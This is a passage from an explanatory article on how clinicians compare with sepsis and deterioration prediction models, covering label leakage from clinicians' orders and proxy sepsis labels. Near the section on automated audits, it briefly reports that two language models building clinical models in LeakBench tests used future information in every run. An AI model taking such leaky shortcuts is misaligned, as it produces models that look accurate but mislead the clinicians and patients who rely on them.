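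A bigger problem is that the physicians' judgments helped determine the outcome used to score them, which was a diagnosis code for sepsis at discharge. A physician who suspects sepsis in the first 15 minutes writes it in the chart and starts treatment. Doctors on the ward then inherit the diagnosis, and the hospital's coders may record it. The code is less likely when the first physician doesn't suspect sepsis.

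The code also leaves out most patients who meet the formal definition. Litell, Guirgis and colleagues (2021), in *Most emergency department patients meeting sepsis criteria are not diagnosed with sepsis at discharge*, applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to the first six hours of emergency visits. About a quarter of the 3,121 patients who met the criteria received a code for sepsis, according to Relias Media's *Certain Patients Might Meet Criteria, Still Do Not Receive Formal Sepsis Diagnosis*. Michael Puskarich, who worked on this study and on the Minneapolis ones, said emergency staff have long suspected that many patients who trigger sepsis alerts don't have sepsis. Some of the patients without the code probably didn't have it, but others may have had sepsis that nobody recognized or wrote down. Patients with the code are those whose doctors agreed that they had sepsis, so they are likely to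 be the easiest for another doctor to spot.

Pandey and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating their analysis with a broader label that required codes for an infection and for organ failure, whether or not anyone had recorded "sepsis." The physicians' accuracy fell only modestly, though their early suspicions could still have influenced which infections their colleagues looked for.

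Morgenstern thinks the label may even have made the physicians look worse than they were, because some of the patients they "missed" may have developed sepsis later in their stay. The study counted only sepsis that the hospital had coded as present on arrival, which should have removed most such cases. He is also concerned that the physicians may have looked better than they would on an ordinary shift, when no observer asks about sepsis and so reminds them to consider it.

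### The patients whom physicians misjudged

Pandey and colleagues treated a rating of 50 or more as a diagnosis of sepsis. At 15 minutes, the physicians correctly identified 227 of the 275 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 83 percent. They also suspected sepsis in 333 of the 2,209 patients without it, a specificity of 85 percent. (The article's text gives 213 instead of 333, but only 333 fits the reported specificity.) Their positive predictive value was therefore about 41 percent, so most of the patients whom these experienced bedside physicians suspected of having sepsis left without that diagnosis.

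These false alarms were most common in older patients and in those with an abnormal temperature, low blood pressure, low oxygen, poor kidney function or an abnormal white cell count. SIRS and SOFA include several of the same signs, which apparently led to false alarms from both the physicians and the scores, but fewer from the physicians.

The physicians missed 48 septic patients at 15 minutes. By 60 minutes they had recognized sepsis in 25 of them, and Pandey and colleagues call these rescue diagnoses. Those 25 patients tended to have more markedly abnormal test results than the 23 whom the physicians still missed. Their median white cell count was 18.9, compared with 13.0, and 28 percent had clear signs of infection in the urine, compared with 9 percent. Pandey and colleagues conclude that hospitals could reduce missed diagnoses by running these tests sooner and alerting clinicians to the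 results.

An alert based on laboratory results might also have helped with some of the remaining 23. Their median lactate was 3.7 millimoles per liter, slightly higher than the 3.3 among patients the physicians had identified at once, and the results were back within the hour. The physicians evidently attributed these results to something else, which was often reasonable in a room of critically ill people, where even the patients without sepsis had a median lactate of about 2.4.

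Of the 48 patients whose sepsis the physicians missed, 42 still received antibiotics within three hours. The median wait was 48 minutes, compared with 38 minutes for patients the physicians identified immediately. A physician who puts the chance of sepsis at 20 percent hasn't ruled it out and may still give antibiotics, so counting every rating below 50 as a miss probably exaggerates how often these physicians failed to act.

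Pandey and colleagues also did not find that an early miss raised the risk of death after they adjusted for age and severity. Two of the 23 patients whose sepsis physicians had still not recognized at 60 minutes died, compared with 40 of the 227 whose sepsis they had recognized at the start. Those numbers are too small to rule out some harm. The review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* summarizes a much larger study with the same pattern, in which 2.3 percent of 3,794 patients with unrecognized sepsis died, compared with 10.4 percent of 7,714 with recognized sepsis. Clinicians seem to miss mostly the milder cases, so an alert that found every patient they missed would save fewer lives than one would expect from the number of missed cases.

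### Ambulance staff and NEWS2

Clinicians did worse in Stockholm. In *Performance of NEWS2, RETTS, clinical judgment and the Predict Sepsis screening tools*, Wallgren, Sjölin and colleagues (2021) followed 323 ambulance patients whose crews already suspected an infection. Each crew included at least one specialist nurse. By the Sepsis-3 definition, 144 patients (45 percent) had sepsis within 36 hours of reaching the hospital. The researchers counted a crew as having identified sepsis if it recorded sepsis as the patient's main condition.

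| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance crew recorded sepsis | 40% | 74% | 55% |
| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 58% | 78% | 68% |
| Predict Sepsis tools (three versions) | 87–91% | 39–49% | 55–58% |

At a threshold of 7, NEWS2 identified more septic patients than the crews did and raised fewer false alarms. The crews did better with the sickest patients, identifying 13 of the 17 who developed septic shock, but one version of the Predict Sepsis tools flagged all 17. Wallgren and colleagues caution that those tools need external validation because they came from the same research project.

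The comparison put the crews at a disadvantage in some ways. They didn't give a probability, and a crew that suspected sepsis but recorded breathing difficulty as the main condition would have counted as missing it. Using Sepsis-3 to define sepsis also favored NEWS2, because NEWS2 overlaps with the SOFA score that Sepsis-3 uses. But the study left out patients whose infection the crews failed to suspect, so the crews' sensitivity among all ambulance patients was probably lower than 40 percent.

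Much of the contrast with Minneapolis may come from how each study defined sepsis. Knack and colleagues used a discharge diagnosis, which tends to favor clinicians, while Wallgren and colleagues used a definition based on measurements, which tends to favor scores. In Stockholm, only 24 of the 142 patients with sepsis and a recorded discharge code had a code for sepsis. If Wallgren and colleagues had used that code as their outcome, they would have measured the crews' accuracy against a very different set of patients.

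Doctors can also seem inaccurate when researchers judge them by what they wrote. *Sepsis recognition in the emergency department* reports that emergency doctors used the term "sepsis" correctly in their discharge letters for only 22 of 54 patients who met sepsis criteria. Some of those doctors may have treated a severe infection properly without calling it sepsis. To find out what clinicians think, researchers have to ask them, as Knack and colleagues did.

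### Predicting death from the record alone

Machine learning clearly outperformed doctors in a Dutch test of a different task. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) studied 1,344 emergency patients in Maastricht who already met criteria for sepsis. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict death within 31 days, using data from the first two hours for 1,244 of the patients, and compared it with four internal medicine physicians on the other 100.

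The model's AUROC was 0.85 and the physicians' was 0.74. The model identified 92 percent of the patients who died, while the physicians identified 72 percent on average, at about the same specificity (78 and 74 percent). The two experienced consultants identified more of the patients who died than the two residents did.

Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model's 92 percent sensitivity means it predicted 12 of 13 deaths. With so few deaths, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 64 percent and nearly 100 percent. The difference in AUROC between the model and the physicians was statistically significant for only some of the physicians. The model also had the advantage of being trained at the hospital where the comparison took place.

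The physicians' main disadvantage was that they never met the patients. They worked from a simulated health record containing past data, and van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate doctors' accuracy. The comparison tested how well doctors interpret a record, which a model trained on more than a thousand similar records should be good at. Van Doorn and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which physicians predicted deaths among emergency patients with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.81. Seeing the patients might have made the physicians more accurate, but still less accurate than the model.

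Better predictions of death don't necessarily change treatment. In MARS-ED, a later randomized trial at the same hospital, physicians saw a machine-learning risk score after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan. The score had an AUROC of 0.84, ReachMD reports, but physicians changed their plan for only one of 644 patients.

### Predicting deterioration on the ward

*Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system* (Arnold, Davis and colleagues, 2019) tested a proprietary score, the Rothman Index, directly against physicians on the general medical wards of a 792-bed American teaching hospital. At the end of the day shift, the researchers asked interns, doctors in their first year of training, to estimate the chance that each of their patients would need the rapid response team or intensive care within 24 hours. They recorded the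 index's risk category at the same time.

Patients deteriorated 35 times over 1,874 patient-days. The Rothman Index had an AUROC of 0.73 and the interns 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More senior doctors predicted about as well as the interns. With only 35 events, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Some of its methods favored the index, since the vendor had already tuned it for this hospital and the researchers grouped its outputs in the way that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients. The interns could also look up the index in the record, so their predictions weren't fully independent of it.

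*Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison in Toronto, with a neural network trained on the hospital's records. A research assistant visited the medical ward each weekday and asked nurses, residents and attending physicians which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The clinicians made 3,374 predictions covering 960 hospitalizations. In 61 of these hospitalizations, the patient died or was transferred to intensive care.

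Verma and colleagues found that the clinicians and the network had about equal F1 scores (0.33 and 0.32), both far higher than that of NEWS (0.12). The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV and suits rare outcomes. The network had a higher AUROC than the clinicians (0.77 versus 0.64), but that comparison is misleading because the clinicians answered only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer has a single threshold, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, while the network's AUROC reflected how it ranked every patient. The network predicted transfers to intensive care better than the clinicians did, but not deaths. Doctors had higher F1 scores than nurses.

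Both teams also reported what happened when the clinician and the model disagreed, which is directly relevant to deciding whether to trust an override. The table shows the share of patients in each group who had the outcome.

| Who rated the patient high-risk | Arnold and colleagues: deteriorated within 24 hours | Verma and colleagues: died or needed intensive care during the stay |
|---|---|---|
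| Both clinician and model | 11.5% | 60.0% |
| Model only | 4.0% | 34.8% |
| Clinician only | 3.7% | 26.5% |
| Neither | 1.0% | 3.7% |

When only the model or only the clinician flagged a patient as high-risk, the model was right at least as often as the clinician. These results don't support the idea that a clinician who disagrees with a deterioration score is usually right. They don't support trusting the score automatically either, because clinicians identified many patients in danger whom it had missed. In Toronto, the clinicians and the network agreed on only 11 of about 88 high-risk predictions. Arnold and colleagues found that a combined model predicted better than either the interns or the index alone, with an AUROC of 0.78 in their main results.

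Nurses in Rome did better against simpler scores. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 361,927 visits to an emergency department over ten years. It compared five early warning scores with the triage nurse's judgment, measured by the urgency category the nurse assigned on arrival. The outcome was death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened in 1.17 percent of visits. The study excluded patients whose condition was already plainly critical.

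The nurses' AUROC was 0.872. ViEWS, an early warning score based on vital signs, was almost the same at 0.875, and the other four scores, including NEWS2, scored lower. But the nurses had fewer false alarms in their most urgent category, which contained about 60 percent of the patients who died or needed intensive care and roughly 12,500 who didn't. Identifying the same percentage with ViEWS would have produced about 21,500 false alarms.

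The nurses also had the vital signs but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that their own judgment added something useful. Part of their success could be self-fulfilling, because patients in the most urgent category see a doctor sooner and may reach intensive care sooner. But that can't explain why the nurses had also placed more than half of the patients who died in that category.

### What clinicians notice that the record lacks

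A clinician can see that a patient is sweating or too breathless to finish a sentence, and can ask how the illness began. A nurse who looked after the same patient yesterday can tell that he has become quieter overnight, even if his pulse and blood pressure haven't changed.

Researchers have tried to put these impressions into a form others can use. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) describes a scale on which nurses rate signs such as a patient's speech, facial expression, skin color, gaze and behavior. Patients also notice changes. According to *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, patients on surgical wards who went on to have complications had often told a nurse that they felt worse.

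Some of this information does reach the record, but late. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues trained models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center on the pager messages that clinicians send one another, because staff often enter data in the record late or inconsistently. A message asking a doctor to come and see a patient may precede the chart entry that explains why.

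Many hospitals let nurses call the rapid response team simply because they are worried about a patient. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) measured how well that worry predicts deterioration. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the rating if their concern changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The team collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts, 93 percent of those it expected.

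The ratings had an AUROC of at least 0.92 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15 percent chance of such a transfer. The researchers reported a likelihood ratio, which is the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of an outcome. For a rating of 3 or 4 it was 17.8:

0.15% × 17.8 ≈ 2.7%

A nurse's rating of 4, the highest, had a likelihood ratio of 40.4 and raised the patient's chance of going to intensive care that day to nearly 6 percent. Many of the patients who didn't go still needed help. Reviewers who didn't know the ratings examined 492 episodes in which nurses had suspected deterioration and confirmed it in 77 percent. Nurses with more than a year of experience were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for newer nurses.

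Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that 0.92 is higher than the AUROC of most published early warning scores, but they didn't calculate an early warning score for the same patients. Two features of the study also raise the figure. The nurses could update their ratings as a patient got worse, so some of the high ratings may have come shortly before the transfer. The nurses' worry also helped cause transfers, because when a rating rose to 3 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other provider 97 percent of the time, and that call could lead to intensive care. The study is a good reason to record nurses' concern, but it doesn't show that nurses predict better than a modern model would.

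Models can use some of this knowledge. The Rothman Index already includes nursing assessments, which may partly explain why it did about as well as the interns. Clinicians' advantage from information the model lacks shrinks as hospitals promptly record more of their bedside impressions.

### Which judgment to trust for which task

The case for clinicians' accuracy is strongest in recognizing sepsis that is already present. If an experienced physician has just examined a very sick patient and suspects sepsis, a low score from a nearly empty record is a poor reason to drop the suspicion. This doesn't apply to every clinician or patient. The Stockholm crews would have caught more cases with NEWS2, and the Minneapolis physicians worked in a well-staffed unit where every patient was obviously ill. Abnormal test results should also carry more weight once they arrive, since the physicians corrected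 about half of their early misses within the hour.

The main reason to buy an early warning system is to predict sepsis hours before it begins, but none of these direct comparisons tested that. ESM v1 rarely alerted before clinicians acted, but that doesn't mean the clinicians could have predicted sepsis much earlier. Morgenstern suggests that the hardest patients are those who arrive with unusual symptoms and become much sicker over the next 24 hours. He thinks a model might help with them, though nobody has shown that it does. Researchers could ask doctors and nurses at the start of each shift which patients will develop sepsis by the end of it, then compare their answers with a score they can't see.

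When clinicians and models have only the patient's record, the evidence leans toward models for predicting death. But Arnold and colleagues cite an older study in which intensive care physicians and a statistical model predicted death within 180 days equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.78. For deterioration on the ward, neither clinicians nor models are reliably more accurate, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning. In the Rothman Index study, patients rated high-risk by only the intern or only the index were nearly four times as likely to deteriorate as patients rated high-risk by neither. Giving those patients a second look would be better than having a rule about whose judgment to follow.

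## When a model's inputs already record the clinician's suspicion

ESM v1's inputs included antibiotic orders, so when a doctor already suspected sepsis, a high score could simply reflect that suspicion, even though it looked like a second opinion. This is a form of label leakage, and it can make a model look accurate in tests even if it tells clinicians little they don't already know.

### From a doctor's order to an alert

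Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2:00 p.m. and suspects a serious infection. At 2:10 she orders a lactate test, blood cultures and an antibiotic, and the orders enter the patient's record at once. At 2:15 the software recalculates the risk score, which now includes the antibiotic order, and the score crosses the alert threshold. The doctor then receives an alert that her patient may have sepsis, the same concern that led her to place the orders.

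In ESM v1's logistic regression, an order adds a fixed weight to the sum z, which multiplies the odds of sepsis by e raised to that weight. A made-up weight of 1.5 would multiply the odds by about 4.5. A patient's risk would then rise from 2 percent to about 8 percent with no change in temperature, pulse or blood pressure. If the alert threshold were 6 percent, the order alone would trigger the alert.

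The training procedure gives orders a large weight because they predict the outcome well. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, show what the strength of this signal depends on. They assume that, among patients whose other data are the same, sepsis affects ordering only through the clinician's suspicion. Then:

P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

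Here b₁ is the share of septic patients in whom clinicians suspect sepsis, and b₀ is the same share among other patients. Clinicians place the order for a share q₁ of the patients they suspect and q₀ of those they don't. Suppose they suspect sepsis in 80 percent of patients who have it and 10 percent of those who don't, and order cultures for 90 percent of suspected patients and 20 percent of the rest. They would then order cultures for 76 percent of septic patients and 27 percent of the others. The difference is (b₁ − b₀)(q₁ − q₀), which is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A model that used only the order would have a sensitivity of 76 percent and a specificity of 73 percent, and all of that accuracy would come from the clinicians.

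### Inputs from after the prediction

A cruder form of label leakage occurs when developers give a model information that nobody had at the time of the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated this on 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained three models to predict death in the hospital from diagnosis codes alone, which coders finalize only after discharge. All three had an AUROC of about 0.97, and the most useful codes included those for brain death and palliative care. The team also reviewed 92 published models that used the same database or its predecessor to predict events during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 used diagnosis codes from the same stay as the events they predicted.

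Developers can prevent this error by checking when each input became available. That check would not have excluded antibiotic orders from ESM v1, because they were already in the record when the software calculated the score. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, a 2023 article, likewise finds that a "no time machine rule" is not enough. It recommends considering when and for whom a model makes its predictions, since some leakage can be appropriate. Yang and colleagues use "leakage" only for information from the future. They treat dependence on clinicians' judgment as a separate problem, which can remain even when every timestamp is valid.

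### Testing ESM v1 before clinicians acted

If a model depends on clinicians' orders, it should become less accurate when researchers discard the scores issued after those orders. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this with ESM v1 on 77,582 adult hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9 percent) involved sepsis. The 2021 Michigan test covered the same hospital and part of the same period, so the two studies are not independent.

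The researchers called orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture treatment indicators, and used the first such order to date clinical recognition. At least one came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 3,193 of the septic hospitalizations, or 84.8 percent. The first was a lactate test in 47 percent of cases, antibiotics in 24 percent and a blood culture in 20 percent. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues note that American quality measures encourage hospitals to treat possible sepsis early, which may help explain why clinicians so often acted before patients met the formal definition.

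They then assigned each hospitalization the highest score that ESM v1 had issued before a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier. The table gives PPV and sensitivity at Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 (0.86–0.87) | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 (0.61–0.63) | 8% | 38% |
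| Scores before the first treatment indicator | 0.47 (0.46–0.48) | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the alert's PPV of 5 percent is the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a patient with an alert was no more likely to develop sepsis than one picked at random. The PPV and sensitivity imply that ESM v1 flagged about a fifth of the patients who went on to have sepsis and about a fifth of those who didn't.

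An order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. A doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything, in which case some scores counted as coming before recognition actually came after it. A clinician may also order fluids for dehydration, or a lactate test as part of a standard set, without suspecting sepsis. Order sets accounted for 38 percent of the lactate orders in this study. When nobody suspected sepsis at the time of the first order, the cut-off came too early and the evaluation discarded scores that could have helped. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating such evaluations with several signs of recognition.

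Kamran and colleagues calculated the AUROC using only the scores from before each type of order. It was 0.53 for blood cultures and 0.61 for fluids. It was 0.49 when the cut-off was the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) and 0.55 when it was the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). The researchers suggest that clinicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so excluding the scores that follow hurts performance most. But the fluid cut-off also removed few scores, because only about 29 percent of septic patients had an order for fluids, typically a few minutes after meeting the criteria.

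### How much of the fall came from having less data

Any model has less data available early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first treatment indicator and 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. To test whether the smaller amount of data explained the drop in accuracy, Kamran and colleagues divided the septic patients into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In all five groups, ESM v1 was less accurate before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the difference shrank as the number of orders rose.

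They also built a baseline model that didn't use clinicians' orders. It was a penalized logistic regression, like ESM v1, but its inputs were vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

| Scores included | ESM v1 AUROC | Baseline model AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first treatment indicator | 0.47 | 0.51 |
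| Fall | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The baseline model lost 0.09 even though it did not use orders. Subtracting that from ESM v1's fall leaves about 0.06 due to its use of orders, while the larger part came from having to predict earlier with less data. This estimate is crude and may understate the role of suspicion, because worried nurses take vital signs more often, which could influence the baseline model too. Kamran and colleagues attribute the fall to both causes. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, says only that her team suspects some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion."

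The study provides evidence that ESM v1 failed to rank patients before clinicians acted, but weaker evidence that label leakage was the main reason. The baseline model barely beat chance in the same test, so removing antibiotic orders from ESM v1 would probably not have been enough to fix it.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

With an AUROC of 0.47, ESM v1 tended to rank septic patients slightly below the others. The confidence interval excludes 0.5, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't follow that a hospital could do better by treating low scores as a sign of higher risk.

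A more likely cause is the use of each patient's highest score. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, and most had a treatment indicator before that, so their top score came from a short period. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. For a patient who never had a treatment indicator, every score in the stay counted, and a longer series has more chances to reach a high value. If scores were independent random numbers, a patient with n of them would have a higher maximum than a patient with m of them with probability

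n / (n + m)

At one score every 20 minutes, five hours gives 15 scores and 86 hours gives 258. If the scores were random and independent, the septic patient would have the higher maximum only about 5 percent of the time. Real scores change slowly from one update to the next, which makes the effect much weaker, but it could easily lower a useless score's AUC from 0.50 to 0.47.

The same effect probably inflates the 0.87. Septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours, three times as long as the others, so they have more chances to reach a high score when all scores count. A similar problem can arise in training. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common leak in which developers follow septic patients only until sepsis begins but follow everyone else until discharge. The model can then use time since admission, or events typical of a patient about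 to go home, as a sign that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

### Whether the test is fair to the model

One could object that this kind of test evaluates the model only on the hardest part of the task. Kamran and colleagues kept the patients whose sepsis clinicians had recognized, but discarded the scores from the period when the illness had become easier to see. Clinicians act fastest on the most obvious cases, so the model has the least time to flag those patients. A score that crosses the threshold five minutes after the doctor's first order gets no credit, even if it is based entirely on vital signs.

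The objection is correct about what the AUROC measures. Moving the cut-off changes which scores count, how sick the patients are at that point and how much data the model has, so Yang and colleagues warn that the fall in AUROC can't be used to measure how much the clinicians contributed. The same model might also look better at a hospital where clinicians recognize sepsis more slowly, because it would have more time before the first order.

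A high score is not an early warning if it comes after the doctor has ordered cultures, however the model produced it. A model can pass this kind of test. ESM v2's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when Wong and colleagues compared the model with clinicians' first orders.

### Models that predict from clinicians' behavior

Researchers had described the problem before anyone measured it in ESM v1. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked whether models build on clinicians' knowledge or merely pick up what clinicians already suspect. They separated data that record clinicians' decisions, such as an unusual test order, from data that describe the patient's body, such as the result of that test. The time of a test can predict survival better than its result, because a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually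 worried about something. In an earlier study that the paper cites, patients with a normal white cell count taken at an unusual hour were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could predict outcomes from clinicians' actions alone by training neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records contained demographics, details of the admission and everything the hospital charged for on the first calendar day, but no vital signs, test results or notes. The researchers compared the networks with published models that used full health records from two hospitals.

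| Outcome | AUROC from billing records | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models had some handicaps. For example, they had only half an hour of data on a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., while the full-record models always had 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model should exceed the billing models' figures before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients.

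The study shows that a high AUROC alone is poor evidence that a model's predictions reflect a patient's physiology, because a model without a single measurement can achieve one. Models with full records may still use physiology. They predicted death clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.95 rather than 0.89, which means they put 5 percent of pairs of patients in the wrong order instead of 11 percent. A charge can also reveal a patient's condition directly, since a hospital bills for a ventilator when someone can't breathe unaided.

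### Predicting without clinicians' orders

A model that relies on test orders can be most misleading when nobody has ordered a test. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this an awareness deadlock. A clinician who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no lactate test, the missing result lowers the model's score, and the clinician takes the low score as confirmation that no test is needed.

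They found an example in a published emergency department model with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97. Its developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this made the model more accurate. The data therefore showed an impossibly low lactate for any patient who had not been tested. In the records that Prasad and colleagues used for training, 51 percent of patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1 percent of those with sepsis. A rule that predicted sepsis for every patient whose clinician ordered the test would have an AUROC of 0.75 on those patients without using the results.

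Prasad and colleagues built an alternative from nine facts available for nearly every patient at triage, including age, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level. Its AUROC was 0.77 on patients held back from training. A second version added whether the patient had a major existing illness and three yes-or-no questions that staff answered after the triage interview. This raised the AUROC to 0.83. qSOFA had an AUROC of 0.63.

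Neither version needs a clinician to suspect sepsis first, but both would raise many false alarms. At a low threshold, the second version had an average sensitivity of 79 percent and specificity of 67 percent across four hospitals. If 5 percent of patients had sepsis, about 11 percent of its alerts would be correct. The researchers also took the answers to the three questions from patients' charts, so they didn't test whether busy triage staff would provide them. They suggest using a simple model like the first version to prompt another test or a second set of vital signs, which would at least provide more data without waiting for a clinician to suspect sepsis.

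Deleting orders from a model's inputs doesn't remove all signs of suspicion. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes instead of every four hours, and a model can detect how often the readings were taken. Notes are even harder to clean, because a doctor may write about a plan before placing any order. The 2026 paper *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* warns that filtering notes by time and deleting obvious terms leaves such indirect signals in place.

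Automated audits can catch some errors. *LeakBench* (2026) checks the source of each input and rejects a model if that information is missing. When two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat, built clinical prediction models without constraints in its tests, each used information from after the prediction time in all 10 runs. But an audit for future information would pass an antibiotic order placed five minutes before the score. Detecting that a model depends on clinicians' suspicion requires a test like the one in Michigan, or a developer who knows why clinicians place each order.

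### An echo for one clinician and a reminder for another

For the doctor who ordered the cultures at 2:10, the alert at 2:15 is an echo. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this under the same assumption as before, that an order carries no information about sepsis beyond the clinician's suspicion and the patient's other data:

P(sepsis | other data, suspicion, order) = P(sepsis | other data, suspicion)

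Someone who already knows everything that determined a clinician's order learns nothing from the order, or from any change it causes in the score. The score's other inputs could still add information, for example if the patient's kidney function has been getting worse for two days and the doctor hasn't noticed.

A colleague may still learn something from the same alert. The doctor may go off shift at 3:00, and the nurse who will give the antibiotic may be with another patient and not have seen the order. Suspicion also doesn't guarantee treatment. In nearly half of the septic hospitalizations in Michigan, the first treatment indicator was a lactate test, and an alert soon afterward could prompt someone to follow up on the result. Yang and colleagues accept that organizing or passing on existing judgment can be valuable. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think models based on clinicians' actions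 could be useful for planning, for example to estimate how sick the patients on a ward are and how many staff it needs.

A hospital that wants reminders may not need a prediction model. A simple rule could notify the charge nurse if a patient has had no antibiotic an hour after a blood culture order. Unlike a risk score, this message would make clear that a colleague already suspects an infection. To judge the reminder, the hospital would need to know how often the recipient was unaware of the order and whether the patient got treatment sooner, rather than the AUROC.

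Treating a risk score as independent evidence can do harm when the score reflects a doctor's own suspicion. Suppose a doctor thinks sepsis unlikely but orders an antibiotic as a precaution, and the order raises the score. A colleague who reads both the order and the score may count the same weak suspicion twice. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related case in which a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The doctor has good reason to override the patient's score, because it stays high only on account of the order.

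## Labels that stand in for the illness

Most sepsis labels count only patients whose clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics or recorded a diagnosis. These are proxy labels, which stand in for an illness that no one can read directly from the record. They still depend on clinicians' suspicion even when antibiotic orders are removed from the model's inputs. A model can predict a proxy label accurately and still be wrong about which patients are ill or when they need treatment.

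### Why doctors disagree about who has sepsis

To diagnose sepsis, a doctor has to decide whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the infection is the cause. Any of these can be unclear. Tom Valley, an intensive care physician, told the University of Michigan that the early symptoms are so vague that it can be hard to tell which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

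Doctors can disagree about a sepsis diagnosis even when they know how the illness turned out. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, five written cases that covered each patient's whole hospital stay. The physicians classified each case as sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock, SIRS alone or none of these. (Under the definitions of the time, "severe sepsis" was roughly what Sepsis-3 now calls sepsis.) Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

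The researchers wrote one of the five cases to be unmistakable, and 90 of the 94 physicians called it septic shock. On the other four, agreement among the physicians was low (kappa 0.11). One of these patients had suspected pneumonia, a history of heart failure, and shock. About a third of the physicians diagnosed septic shock, while 30 percent chose "none of these." Physicians who felt strongly confident in applying the definitions agreed no better than the rest.

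Only about one in six of the physicians Rhee and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and a short written case leaves out much that a doctor would see at the bedside. But the respondents' explanations suggest that they understood the definitions and disagreed about the patients. Some thought the organ dysfunction was too mild to count, and others attributed it to something other than the infection.

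Software that applies Sepsis-3 to health records avoids this disagreement because it doesn't assess what caused the organ dysfunction. It counts a rise in the SOFA score around the time of a suspected infection toward a sepsis label, even if the score rose because a drug damaged the patient's kidneys. This makes the label consistent, which is useful for research, but not necessarily correct.

### What each label counts

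| Label | What it counts | What it tends to miss | When sepsis begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | A diagnosis of sepsis coded at discharge | Sepsis that nobody diagnosed or wrote down | The code gives no time |
| Sepsis-3, applied to records | Culture and antibiotics, plus a SOFA rise of 2 or more | Untreated sepsis | First culture or antibiotic, or when all criteria are met |
| SEP-1 | Documented suspicion of infection, two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction | Sepsis without SIRS signs or a documented suspicion | When the last criterion is met |
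| Adult Sepsis Event | Blood culture, four days of antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Untreated sepsis and patients who don't receive intensive treatment | Often the first culture or antibiotic |
| Physician review | Cases that reviewers judge to be sepsis | Signs that nobody recorded | The reviewer's estimate, if the study asks for one |

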